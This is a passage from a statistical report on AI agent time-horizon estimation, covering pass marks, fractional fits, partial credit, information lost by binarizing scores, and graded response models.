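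GPT-5.5 fully completed 13.0% of all tasks, with a mean score of 49.5%. The study reports that partial scores stay high on the longest tasks, but it breaks down only full completion by human time. A success curve for graded work on this benchmark would need the same breakdown for partial scores. Even with full completion as the pass mark, the 50% horizon would be an extrapolation, because GPT-5.5 fully completed well under 50% of the shortest group of tasks.

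The two averages only loosely constrain the pass rate at the half mark. With 13.0% of runs at full credit and a mean of 49.5%, the share of runs with at least half credit could be as low as 13%, if the rest scored a little under one half, or as high as 86%, if most of the rest scored exactly one half and the others zero. With a slope of 1, the horizon at the half mark could be anywhere from the same as at the full mark to about 40 times as long.

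The averages support the idea that a run has one underlying quality. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 49.5% chance of passing each of a task's roughly 27 checkpoints, it would complete the task less than once in 100 million runs, but it does so in 13% of runs. Passed checkpoints clearly cluster by task, and perhaps also by run.

The gap between partial and full credit varies across tasks. On the ten tasks whose circumstances change while the agent works, for example when a new email arrives, GPT-5.5 had a mean score of 46.2% and completed three (30.0%). On the 30 tasks that involve editing images, video, audio or 3D models, it had a mean score of 47.0% and completed two (6.7%). With so few completions, the difference could partly be luck, but differences of this kind flatten the curve when the pass mark moves.

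The shift may also differ between agents. When Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could both make several tool calls per step, Opus 4.7 completed more of the tasks (18.2%) but had a slightly lower mean score (48.9%). If changing the pass mark shifted all agents' curves equally, and their slopes were the same, completion rate and mean score would rank the agents the same way. However, the gap in mean scores is small enough that the reversal may be noise.

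*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed data on the distribution of scores. It tested 17 AI models on 46 long command-line tasks, such as repairing a scientific data pipeline or reproducing an experiment, with 90 minutes for each. A script divides each task into subtasks and returns a weighted average of the subtask scores. The pass rates below come from the paper's counts for all 782 runs. The last column applies the odds formula with an assumed slope of 1.

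| Pass mark | Runs that pass | Share | Horizon relative to that at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 223 | 28.5% | 1 |
| 0.75 | 140 | 17.9% | 0.55 |
| 0.85 | 118 | 15.1% | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 6.4% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 25 | 3.2% | 0.08 |

The horizon at the half mark would be about 12 times as long as at the full mark, compared with four times for the invented agent. With a slope of 0.8, it would be 22 times as long. These figures are rough because they pool AI models of very different ability. The slope with respect to human time is also unknown, because the benchmark measures length in agent steps and running time.

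A given increase in the pass mark shortens the implied horizon far more near the top of the scale. Raising the mark from 0.75 to 0.85 cuts it by less than a fifth, while raising the mark from 0.95 to 1 halves the horizon. Li and colleagues use 0.95 as their main mark and call it relaxed, but more runs scored between 0.85 and 0.95 (68) than reached 0.95.

Some of those near misses come from single tasks on which many agents lose points. On one legal task, seven different AI models stopped on their own with about 20 minutes left and scored between 0.80 and 0.87. All seven runs pass at a mark of 0.8 and fail at 0.9. One such task among a few dozen can noticeably change the pass rate for tasks of similar length.

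A very strict pass mark can also make a horizon impossible to estimate. Ten of the 17 AI models had no run with full credit. When a model has no passing runs, the likelihood keeps rising as its horizon approaches zero, so the data can only put an upper limit on the horizon.

The strongest system in that comparison, Grok 4.5, had a mean score of 0.51 and passed 13 of its 46 tasks at a pass mark of 0.95 and nine at the full mark. At a slope of 1, the stricter mark divides its horizon by about 1.6. For the other 16 systems combined, passes fall from 37 to 16 and the horizon is divided by about 2.4. Stricter marks may therefore widen Grok 4.5's lead, but it lost only four passes, which is too few to establish that the difference is real.

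*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an extended version with 77 tasks and a three-hour limit. GPT-6 Astra passed 37 tasks at a pass mark of 0.95 and 33 at the full mark, with a mean score of 0.69. Raising the mark lowers its odds of passing from 0.93 to 0.75, which shortens the horizon by only 19% at a slope of 1. The horizon changes little because the agent got full marks on most of the tasks where it scored at least 0.95.

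The new version also shows how much scores depend on the way designers award credit. In thirty of its tasks, the agent must work out from examples how a program behaves and write one that does the same on hidden cases. The 15 AI models averaged 0.221 on these tasks under pass-or-fail scoring and 0.653 on a six-stage scale that gives credit for progress. Easier early stages would have produced a larger gap from the same runs.

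Neither version includes human times. Few benchmarks report how long a task takes a human, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks for AI agents. *OSWORLD 2.0* does, but its times are for the whole task. The second terminal benchmark runs its scoring script every 30 minutes, so it records roughly when an agent reaches each score. Doing the same with human testers would give the fraction $r$ needed for a matched horizon at a lower pass mark.

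## What happens if raw scores go straight into the fit?

An analyst who doesn't want to choose a pass mark can fit METR's formula directly to the graded scores. This fractional fit gives a mean-score horizon, which is the human time at which the agent's expected score is one half.

### Why a pass-or-fail formula accepts fractions

Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, justified this use of the formula for a problem in economics. They studied the share of a company's workers who join its 401(k) plan, an American workplace pension. In about 40% of their data, that share was exactly 1. Graded agent scores can also pile up at exactly 0 or 1, and common methods for fractions handle such data badly. A straight line can predict values below 0 or above 1, log-odds are infinite at 0 and 1, and a beta distribution gives exact zeros and ones no probability.

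Papke and Wooldridge kept the formula for pass-or-fail data. For a run with score $s$ and a predicted value $p$, it is $s\ln p + (1-s)\ln(1-p)$. Over many runs with a mean score of $m$, the average is

$$m\ln p + (1-m)\ln(1-p),$$

and its derivative, $m/p - (1-m)/(1-p)$, is zero only at $p = m$. The best prediction is therefore the mean score, however the individual scores spread around it. With enough data the fit finds the right curve, provided that the mean really follows a curve of the assumed shape. Statisticians call the formula a quasi-likelihood in this use, because it is no longer the probability of the observed data.

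Papke and Wooldridge found that the statistical packages they knew either rejected fractional outcomes or converted them to 0 or 1 before fitting, so an analyst could binarize scores without meaning to. A program that accepts only 0 and 1 can still do a fractional fit if it allows weights. A run that scores 0.3 is entered as a success with weight 0.3 and a failure with weight 0.7, which gives the same formula as fitting the score directly.

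Least squares, which minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores, also estimates the mean score. In its March 2026 note, METR tried it on pass-or-fail results because it reduces the influence of predictions close to 0 or 1. Papke and Wooldridge prefer the pass-or-fail formula because least squares is inefficient when scores vary more at some predicted values than at others.

### Standard errors

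Ordinary logistic regression assumes that a result with mean $m$ has variance $m(1-m)$, which is correct for passes and failures. Graded scores vary less. A number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as its own square, so

$$\text{Var}(s) = E[s^2] - m^2 \le m - m^2 = m(1-m),$$

with equality only if every score is 0 or 1. The invented agent of the previous section, with a 60-minute horizon at full credit and a 240-minute horizon at half credit, earns 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often on two-hour tasks. Its mean score there is 0.5 and its variance is 1/6, where the software assumes 1/4. If all tasks were like this one and all runs independent, the reported standard errors would be about 22% too large.

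Repeated runs of the same task have the opposite effect. If an agent fails a task for a reason that recurs in every run, eight runs provide little more information than one, and software that treats them as independent reports error estimates that are too small.

Papke and Wooldridge's remedy is to replace the assumed variance with the misses that actually occurred. For an unweighted logistic curve, with $x_i = (1, \ln t_i)$ as a column of two numbers, they compute

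$$A = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad B = \sum_i (s_i - p_i)^2\,x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

The standard errors are the square roots of the diagonal of $A^{-1}BA^{-1}$. Ordinary software uses $A^{-1}$ instead of this product. The formula still requires independent observations, so each task, or better, each family of tasks, should count as one observation.

METR computes its confidence intervals by drawing task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and refitting the curve each time. This procedure uses neither formula and works unchanged for graded scores.

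### An average over every pass mark

A run that scores 0.7 passes at every mark up to 0.7 and fails at every mark above it. It therefore passes at 70% of all possible marks, and its score equals that share. Averaging over runs gives

$$E[s] = \int_0^1 P(s \ge c)\,dc,$$

so the mean score is the chance of reaching the pass mark $c$, averaged over all marks from 0 to 1. The fit inherits this averaging. METR's estimates of $h$ and $\beta$ depend on an agent's results only through two sums, $\sum w_i S_i$ and $\sum w_i S_i \ln t_i$. When $S_i$ is a mean score, each sum is the average of the sums that the analyst would get at the separate marks.

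A fractional fit uses every pass mark at once and gives a mark of 0.05 as much weight as a mark of 0.95. The designer of the scoring script in effect chooses the pass mark by deciding how many points each part of the task earns.

For the invented agent, every mark up to 0.5 gives the half-credit curve and every mark above it gives the full-credit curve. The mean score is one half where

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{240}{240+t} + \frac{60}{60+t}\right) = \frac{1}{2},$$

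which simplifies to $t^2 = 60 \times 240$. The mean-score horizon is 120 minutes, between the 60 minutes at full credit and the 240 at half credit. It must lie between the shortest and longest horizons at any mark, because on shorter tasks every curve is above one half and on longer tasks every curve is below it.

The averaged curve is flatter than the two it combines and is not exactly logistic. A logistic curve fitted to the agent's mean scores at 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and 16 hours has a slope of 0.91 instead of 1 and comes within half a percentage point of all four scores. Its 80% horizon is 26 minutes, compared with 15 minutes when a pass requires full credit and 60 minutes when it requires half credit. If the scoring scripts give partial credit only on the two longer tasks and the shorter ones require full credit, the 50% horizon is 81 minutes and the 80% horizon drops to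 about 12 minutes.

Under some scoring schemes, an agent has no mean-score horizon. If a script gives half the points for a first step that the agent always completes, such as setting up the software, the agent's mean score never falls below one half, even on tasks it almost never finishes.

Fractional scoring can also lower an agent's results. A run that just reaches a target of 0.7 counts as 1 after binarizing but as 0.7 in a fractional fit. An agent that scores 0.9 in every run of an easy task gets a 90% result, and METR's March note warns that a 90% result where the curve predicts 99.9% can noticeably flatten the fitted curve. So partial credit on hard tasks and lost points on easy ones both make the curve shallower.

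### Half marks every time, or full marks half the time

Suppose one agent scores 0.5 in all eight runs at a task, and another scores 1 in four runs and 0 in the other four. Both have a mean of 0.5, so both contribute $0.5\ln p + 0.5\ln(1-p)$ to the fit, and their estimated horizons are identical if they do equally well on the other tasks. With a pass mark of 0.5, the steady agent passes every run, but with a mark of 0.6 it passes none. The erratic agent passes half its runs with either mark.

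Which agent is more useful depends on what the user can do with the output. A user who can recognize finished work could run the erratic agent three times and, if the runs are independent, have a 7/8 chance of getting at least one complete solution. The steady agent never produces one. A user who plans to finish the job by hand may prefer the steady agent, because its output always earns half the points and gives them something to build on. The robust standard errors would reflect the difference in consistency, but the horizon would not. A later section covers statistical models that keep the score levels separate and can therefore distinguish the two agents.

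### The choice of scale

Reference points affect a fractional fit, although they don't affect which runs pass at the testers' average. In the earlier example, the training script takes 400 seconds as supplied and scores 0. The table shows how an agent would score on three reasonable scales if every run ended with a 200-second script. The last column gives the horizon that this eight-hour task alone would imply at a slope of 0.8.

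| Scale | Score for 200 seconds | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of time, reference solution 100 seconds | 0.50 | 8 hours |
| Logarithm of time, reference solution 50 seconds | 0.33 | 3.4 hours |
| Plain seconds, reference solution 100 seconds | 0.67 | 19 hours |

An agent can also score above 1 by beating the reference solution. On the first scale, an 80-second script scores 1.16, and the formula becomes $1.16\ln p - 0.16\ln(1-p)$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The analyst must either cap such scores at 1, which discards how far the agent exceeded the reference, or pick a stronger reference, which lowers every other score.

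Some RE-Bench scores, such as the share of programming problems solved, already run from 0 to 1, but 0.5 isn't set to match human performance. If testers solve 40% of the Rust problems in eight hours, an equally good agent has a mean score of 0.40. With a slope of 0.8, the fit would give that agent a horizon of 4.8 hours instead of eight. An analyst could fix this by rescaling each task's scores so that the testers' mean is 0.5, but the result would then depend on human scores again.

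### METR's check in 2025

Kwa and colleagues ran a fractional fit, which they call continuous scoring, as one of their robustness checks. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at nearly two hours, compared with about an hour from pass-or-fail results. METR (2026) lists the pass-or-fail estimate on the original suite as 56 minutes, with a confidence interval of 28 to 94 minutes, so the fractional estimate is above the interval. In its March note, METR found that reasonable alternatives to its fitting method generally give estimates inside the intervals, but it didn't test this one.

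Some of the gap between the two estimates may come from differences in how they were produced. Kwa and colleagues used these checks to choose their method, so they ran them on a slightly different version of their pipeline, with a somewhat different set of human attempts and different rules for filtering successes.

The researchers saw one advantage in continuous scoring: it probably captures more signal from the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. After binarizing, six AI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o had average success rates of 0.00 on RE-Bench, so the pass rates don't show which of them came closest. The 0.07 for o1 is hardly more informative. Raw scores can distinguish a run that made half of the possible progress from one that made none.

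Kwa and colleagues concluded that fitting raw scores directly overstates the time horizons of recent AI models, because an average score of 0.5 is usually easier to reach than a human-level result in half of the runs. The human times don't correct for this, since they are the times people need to reach the full target.

They also thought that continuous scoring probably made the growth trend too steep, because longer tasks more often allow partial credit. An early AI model with a horizon of seconds gets its estimate mostly from short tasks that are simply right or wrong, so partial credit changes the estimate little. A recent model gets much of its estimate from tasks of an hour or more, where partial credit is common. The size of the distortion depends on the period measured. The horizon doubled about 10.8 times between GPT-2 (two seconds) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (an hour). If partial credit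 adds one doubling to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon and none to GPT-2's, the average doubling time shortens by roughly 8%. Between the original GPT-4 (about five minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled only 3.4 times, so one more doubling shortens the doubling time by up to 23%.

OpenAI's o3 was above the long-run trend in the main analysis ($p = 0.006$), and Kwa and colleagues report that it remained above the trend under continuous scoring. This is good evidence that o3's lead didn't depend on runs that narrowly cleared the pass marks. It is weaker evidence that progress had accelerated, because continuous scoring is likely to favour recent AI models.

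METR has continued to use pass-or-fail scores in its later analyses. It re-estimated results for 14 AI models in January 2026 and tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve in a March note, but it didn't repeat the continuous-scoring check in either. The update log on its web page lists no such check through the 8 May 2026 entry. METR has released data for both versions of its task suite, so outsiders could repeat the check wherever the files include graded scores.

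### Fitting a curve to published averages

Mean scores also enter horizon estimates when an analyst has only a benchmark's published results. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks without running any agents on them for the main results. Where METR had scores for single tasks or for groups of tasks, such as LiveCodeBench's easy, medium and hard problems, it estimated the horizon and the slope by maximum likelihood.

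Many benchmarks publish only one overall percentage, which can't determine two numbers. For these METR assumed a slope and searched for the horizon $h$ at which the average predicted score equals the published average $\bar{s}$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t_i)\big) = \bar{s}.$$

The left side rises steadily with $h$, so the equation has only one solution. The equation is the first of the two conditions that an ordinary fit satisfies, without the weights. The second condition, which sets the slope, needs results by task length. For multiple-choice questions, METR also allowed for lucky guesses.

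METR set the slope to 0.6, the average slope on its own suite. This slope is per doubling of human time, since METR says a slope of 0.25 means the odds of failure grow 1.28-fold per doubling, and $e^{0.25}$ is about 1.28. In the natural-log units of the earlier formulas, 0.6 becomes about 0.87, which agrees with 80% horizons about five times shorter than 50% horizons.

On METR's own suite, horizons estimated from overall average scores were within a factor of two of the original estimates and usually within 25%. The method did worse on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than the assumed one. There it estimated a much longer horizon for o4-mini based on its high overall score, although its results by difficulty showed only a modest gain. METR warns that errors can be large when an agent's horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

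Most of these benchmarks appear to score answers as right or wrong, including the science questions in GPQA and the competition mathematics in MATH and AIME. METR had already converted the graded tasks in its own suite to pass or fail. On such benchmarks the published average is a pass rate, and the method estimates an ordinary 50% horizon from less data. METR doesn't say whether any of the others, such as the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, awards partial credit. Its self-driving estimate is based on the distance Tesla cars travel between driver interventions, not on scores.

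The same method applied to a graded benchmark would give a mean-score horizon, which can differ greatly from one based on completion rates. If all the tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* took people equally long and the slope were 0.87, GPT-5.5's mean score of 49.5% would give a horizon about nine times as long as its completion rate of 13.0% would. That slope would also be doubtful, because it comes from pass-or-fail results and partial credit changes how steeply scores fall as human time increases.

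## How much information does a pass mark discard?

Kwa and colleagues expected raw scores on the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks to carry more information than passes and failures. Fisher information measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity, so it can quantify the difference. If luck varies from run to run as a logistic success curve implies, a pass mark discards at least a quarter of a run's information, and nearly all of it on tasks that an agent almost always passes or almost always fails. The loss for a published horizon is much smaller because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between tasks.

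### Fisher information for passes and failures

Suppose an agent passes a task with unknown probability $p$. A run has a result $y$, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the logarithm of its probability is $y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)$. The derivative of this with respect to $p$ is $1/p$ after a pass and $-1/(1-p)$ after a failure. Fisher information is the average of the derivative's square:

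$$I(p) = p\cdot\frac{1}{p^2} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{(1-p)^2} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

A large derivative means that a slightly different $p$ would have made the result noticeably more or less likely, so the result helps to distinguish neighbouring values of $p$. Information from independent runs adds up, and no unbiased estimate of $p$ can have a variance below one divided by the total. At $p = 0.5$, eight runs have a total information of $8 \times 4 = 32$, so an unbiased estimate based on passes and failures alone has a standard error of at least $\sqrt{1/32}$, about 0.18. The share of runs that pass has exactly this standard error.

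### Graded scores compared with passes

The formula for shifting a pass mark gave each run an underlying quality. Measured in log-odds, that quality is

$$x = \theta + \varepsilon, \qquad \theta = \beta(\ln h - \ln t),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is luck from the standard logistic distribution. For a known slope $\beta$ and human time $t$, an estimate of $\theta$ is also an estimate of the horizon $h$.

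Suppose first that the graded score reveals $x$ exactly. Let $u = \sigma(x-\theta)$, which is the share of the agent's runs that turn out worse than this one. The density of $x$ is $u(1-u)$, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to $\theta$ is $2u - 1$. Since $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a graded run has an information of

$$\int_0^1 (2u-1)^2\,du = \frac{1}{3}.$$

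Now suppose the analyst sees only whether $x$ exceeds a pass mark $c$. The agent passes with probability $p = \sigma(\theta - c)$, which changes with $\theta$ at the rate $p(1-p)$. The information about $\theta$ is the square of that rate times $I(p)$, which comes to $p(1-p)$. Dividing by one third gives the share of the information that survives the pass mark:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1/3} = 3p(1-p).$$

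The table also gives the share for luck that follows a bell curve.

| Pass rate | Share kept, logistic luck | Pass-or-fail runs worth one graded run | Share kept, bell-curve luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 1.3 | 64% |
| 75% or 25% | 56% | 1.8 | 54% |
| 90% or 10% | 27% | 3.7 | 34% |
| 99% or 1% | 3% | 34 | 7% |

A few score levels recover most of the loss. A level that contains a share $\pi$ of the runs covers a band of $u$ that is $\pi$ wide. The analyst can't tell where in the band a run fell, and so loses the variation of $2u-1$ inside it, which is $\pi^2/3$. Averaging over the levels and dividing by one third gives

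$$\text{share kept} = 1 - \sum_k \pi_k^3.$$

With two levels, the share of information kept is again $3p(1-p)$. With $K$ equally likely levels it is $1 - 1/K^2$, so three levels keep 89% and four keep 94%.

Score levels that few runs reach add much less information. On 16-hour tasks, the invented agent from earlier sections earns full credit in 6% of its runs, half credit in 14% and none in 80%. A pass mark at full credit keeps 17% of the information, and one at half credit keeps 48%. Using all three levels keeps only slightly more than 48%, because 80% of runs still get the same score. A checkpoint that distinguished among those runs would help more than finer scoring near full credit.

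These shares are upper limits on what an analyst could gain from scores, because they are calculated as if the analyst already knew where each level falls on the quality scale. A graded-response model has to estimate those positions from the same data.

### What statisticians say about cutting scores in two

Statisticians have warned against dichotomizing (their word for binarizing) for decades. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) builds on Cohen's 1983 analysis. If two quantities follow bell curves, splitting one at its mean shrinks their correlation to 0.798 of its original value. The square of 0.798 is 0.64, the share in the table's last column.

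MacCallum and colleagues drew 50 simulated pairs from a population with a correlation of 0.4. The sample correlation was 0.30 and statistically significant ($p = 0.03$). Splitting one variable at its median reduced the correlation to 0.21, which was no longer significant ($p = 0.15$), and splitting both reduced it to 0.06. Splitting can also create an effect. In their second example, one of two predictors had no effect on the outcome in a regression, but it became significant when they split both predictors at the median.

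Medical trials show the same pattern. In the blog post *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, Erik (2026) describes a study he wrote with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell, which covers 21,435 randomized trials. The two thirds with a binary outcome had more participants on average than the rest, but larger standard errors and fewer significant results. Some outcomes, such as death, are binary by nature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of converting graded outcomes to binary ones.

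Most of these critics allow exceptions. According to MacCallum and colleagues, anyone who splits a variable in two has to argue either that the discarded detail is essentially error around two real categories, or that some benefit makes up for the loss. Senn (2003), in *Disappointing dichotomies*, grants that "cured" and "not cured" may be the only meaningful categories in a trial of a drug against infection. The review *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) accepts a split when a variable is highly skewed or is nonlinearly related to another.

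Converting scores to pass or fail can even gain precision when a scale is less reliable at one end. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* examined a rating of how well patients respond to lithium. In simulated data with this uneven reliability, a cut towards the tail of the scale detected associations more often than the full score or a cut at the median. When scores were equally reliable across the scale, the full score did better.

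Graded agent scores could fall under this exception. If an agent gets its first few points by accident, for example because a checkpoint accepts an empty file with the right name, differences among low scores are mostly noise and a pass mark removes them. This defence is hard to make for a runtime in seconds or a count of solved problems, because solving 68 of 175 problems is plainly better than solving 21.

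Having to make a yes-or-no decision doesn't by itself justify reducing scores to pass or fail. One reader of Erik's post pointed out that a coach who has to pick or reject a runner still wants the stopwatch to show seconds. Another noted that a treatment can change how much patients vary without changing their average, and that comparing the shares of patients above a cut-off can detect this when comparing averages can't. Erik replied that whether such a detection counts as a false result is partly a matter of opinion. For agents, a change in variability is a real difference, as with the steady and erratic agents that had the same mean score. The calculations above leave this case out because they hold the amount of random variation fixed.

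### Why a horizon gains less

Many of METR's tasks are scored only as right or wrong. The scoring script for these tasks doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, so a better analysis could recover information only from the tasks with graded scores.

Even there, luck between runs is the smaller source of error. Tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for AI models, and an agent's horizon depends on which of them happen to be in the suite. Consider tasks at an agent's horizon, where it succeeds half the time on average. Suppose its true success probability differs from task to task with a variance of 0.16, and that the average variance of a single run around its task's probability is 0.09. The two add up to 0.25, the variance of any pass-or-fail result with a mean of one half. With six runs per task, the observed success rate of a task has a variance of

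$$0.16 + \frac{0.09}{6} = 0.175.$$

If the analyst could remove all luck between runs, the variance would still be 0.16. The standard error would fall by a factor of $\sqrt{0.16/0.175} = 0.956$, or about 4%. With 100 such tasks, it would fall from 4.2 to 4.0 percentage points. At a slope of 0.8, the standard error of the horizon would fall from about 21% to 20%. Running each task 12 times instead of six would lower the standard error by only 2%, whereas doubling the number of tasks would lower it by 29%.

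The variance of 0.16 is an assumption, but METR's data give it some support. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and the shared-slope logistic curve gave the right success rates. Repeated runs are therefore partly redundant, so one of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models gives less weight to agent–task pairs with many runs.

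Those percentages cover tasks of every length, including many so easy or so hard that we would expect all runs to agree. The contrast is greater at the horizon, where six independent runs with a 50% chance of success each would all agree only 3% of the time. With the variances in the example and beta-distributed success probabilities, about 60% of tasks would have a unanimous record. GPT-5 had a unanimous record on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, which suggests that the example is roughly realistic.

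Luck between runs matters more when an analyst compares two agents on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that a suite with too many easy tasks would raise every agent's horizon, so errors in the agents' horizons largely move together. If half of the task-to-task variance is common to both agents, the difference between their success rates has a variance per task of 0.16 from the tasks and 0.03 from the runs. Removing the luck between runs would lower the standard error of the difference by about 8%. Across their 2025 suite, Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between AI models in which tasks they complete, though part of it reflects task length.

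### Tasks with a unanimous record

The 4% figure is the limit for an analyst who uses scores only to estimate each task's pass rate more precisely. On the many tasks where every run passes or every run fails, scores can also show how far the agent is from the pass mark.

On the Rust task, with its invented pass mark of 70 problems, one agent solves between 60 and 68 problems in each of six runs, and another solves between five and ten. The raw scores clearly separate the two agents, but both have a record of zero passes out of six, so they contribute the same term to the fit. That record is weak evidence, because an agent with a true pass rate of 39% would still fail all six runs about 5% of the time.

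A graded run gives the same information about $\theta$, one third, however far the agent is from the pass mark. Six graded runs would therefore give $\theta$ a standard error of $\sqrt{3/6} = 0.71$. At a slope of 0.8, that corresponds to a factor of 2.4 in the horizon implied by this one task. If the six runs are scored only as pass or fail, the factor is 2.8 when the agent passes half of the time. An agent with a true pass rate of 99% passes all six runs 94% of the time, and the task alone then puts no upper limit on the horizon.

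Graded scores could improve a horizon by more than 4% if they placed every task exactly on the quality scale. The luck $\varepsilon$ in METR's curve covers differences between tasks as well as between runs, because the curve averages over tasks. With exact placement, the 75% in the first row of the table would apply to that combined variation. The standard error from tasks at the horizon could then fall by up to 13%, since $\sqrt{0.75} = 0.87$, and tasks far from the horizon would add to that gain. Every task would need a graded score to reach that limit, and a given score would have to mean the same quality on each task.

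The gain from keeping graded scores also depends on the scores varying. An agent that can't get the supplied code to run scores zero on every hard task, so its graded scores are as uninformative as its pass rate. By contrast, METR reports that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every run of the Rust task, and the number of problems it solved would show whether it cleared the mark narrowly or by a wide margin. The margin matters because the RE-Bench tasks lengthened this agent's estimated horizon by several hours.

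### Can a pass mark make steady progress look sudden?

Binarizing scores can also distort the shape of progress. Some skills, called "emergent abilities", seem to be absent from smaller language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposes that this abruptness often comes from how researchers score the answers.

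Suppose a task has ten independent steps, each of which succeeds with probability $q$, and the task fails if any step fails. The whole task then succeeds with probability $q^{10}$. Improving each step from 0.5 to 0.6 raises overall success from 0.1% to 0.6%, too small a change to detect in a few dozen runs. Improving each step from 0.9 to 0.95 raises it from 35% to 60%. With partial credit for each step, the second improvement would raise the average score from 9 to 9.5 out of ten.

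Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic answers from four versions of GPT-3, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, in two ways. When they marked each answer entirely right or wrong, performance on four- or five-digit answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they counted how many symbols in the same answers needed correcting, performance improved smoothly. By adding more test questions, they also found that even the small versions were right more often than chance.

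They also examined claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of the claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing measures. Their formula assumes that each symbol in an answer is right or wrong independently of the others. They admit this is untrue, but the formula still reproduced the general pattern. The assumption fits agents even less well, as the clustering of passed checkpoints on *OSWORLD 2.0* showed.

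This effect has less influence on a horizon, the longest task an agent completes half the time, than on a success rate for tasks of one length. In the ten-step example, halving the error per step raises the horizon from about 6.6 steps to 13.5, and halving it again roughly doubles the horizon again. A suite with tasks of many lengths will show each of these gains on some of its tasks. The RE-Bench tasks all have the same human time, so they can go from mostly failed to mostly passed within one generation of AI models.

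Whether to call the jump an illusion depends partly on what the user needs. Someone who needs all ten steps gets 60 finished tasks out of 100 instead of 35, and partial credit would hide most of that gain. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues don't tell researchers to avoid all-or-nothing measures. They argue that if a smoother measure makes the improvement predictable, the ability wasn't emergent in the sense that had worried people.

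Later experiments found jumps that remain when the measure changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested AI models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions throughout training. It scored them by accuracy and by two continuous measures, one of which was the probability they gave to the correct option. All three measures began to improve only after the training error had dropped below a certain level.

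*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact matching with the error on the worst symbol in each answer. This measure still requires every symbol to be right but has no sharp cut-off. Small models trained to add numbers still fell into two groups, one good and one bad, so the cut-off alone hadn't caused the split. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

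These experiments studied AI models of different sizes or at different stages of training, and none measured horizons. On a single graded task, it is easier to tell whether a jump in the pass rate reflects a similar jump in ability. The pass rate on the Rust task rose from 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. If the older agent usually fell a few problems short of the pass mark and the newer one cleared it by a few, the gain in ability was modest, but if the newer agent solved twice as many problems, the gain was large.

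## How do item models with ordered levels estimate a horizon?

Many graded scores fall into a few ordered levels, such as no credit, half credit and full credit. Item response models for ordered levels use all the levels at once and estimate a horizon for each. They come from educational testing, where some questions earn partial marks.

### The graded response model

Samejima developed the graded response model in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores* (1969), with tests of reasoning in mind. Questions that demand deep thought take a long time, so an examinee can answer only a few, and marking each one right or wrong yields little information. METR has the same problem with eight-hour tasks.

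Number the levels from 0 for no credit to $K$ for full credit. Any level above 0 can serve as a pass mark, and each mark has its own curve for the chance of a pass. Samejima gives all these curves the same slope and lets their difficulties differ. With human time in the formula, the chance that a run reaches level $k$ or higher is

$$P(\text{level} \ge k) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t + d_k)\big), \qquad d_K = 0.$$

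The offset $d_k$ measures how much easier level $k$ is to reach than full credit. Full credit has an offset of zero, so its curve is METR's curve and $h$ is the ordinary 50% horizon. The curve for level $k$ crosses 50% at a human time of $h e^{d_k}$, which is the agent's level horizon.

Subtracting neighbouring curves gives the chance that a run ends at exactly level $k$:

$$P(\text{level} = k) = P(\text{level} \ge k) - P(\text{level} \ge k+1).$$

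Every run reaches level 0, so $P(\text{level} \ge 0) = 1$, and no run goes beyond full credit, so $P(\text{level} \ge K+1) = 0$.

The invented agent with horizons of 60 minutes at full credit and 240 minutes at half credit fits this model with $\beta = 1$ and a half-credit offset of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. On a 240-minute task, it earns at least half credit with probability $240/480 = 0.5$ and full credit with probability $60/300 = 0.2$. It therefore gets no credit in 50% of its runs, half credit in 30% and full credit in 20%. Both horizons are measured in the time people need for the whole task.

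An analyst fits the model by choosing the $h$, $\beta$ and offsets that make the observed levels most probable. Suppose ten runs of the 240-minute task end with five at no credit, three at half credit and two at full credit. With the parameter values above, these runs add $5\ln 0.5 + 3\ln 0.3 + 2\ln 0.2$ to the log-likelihood.

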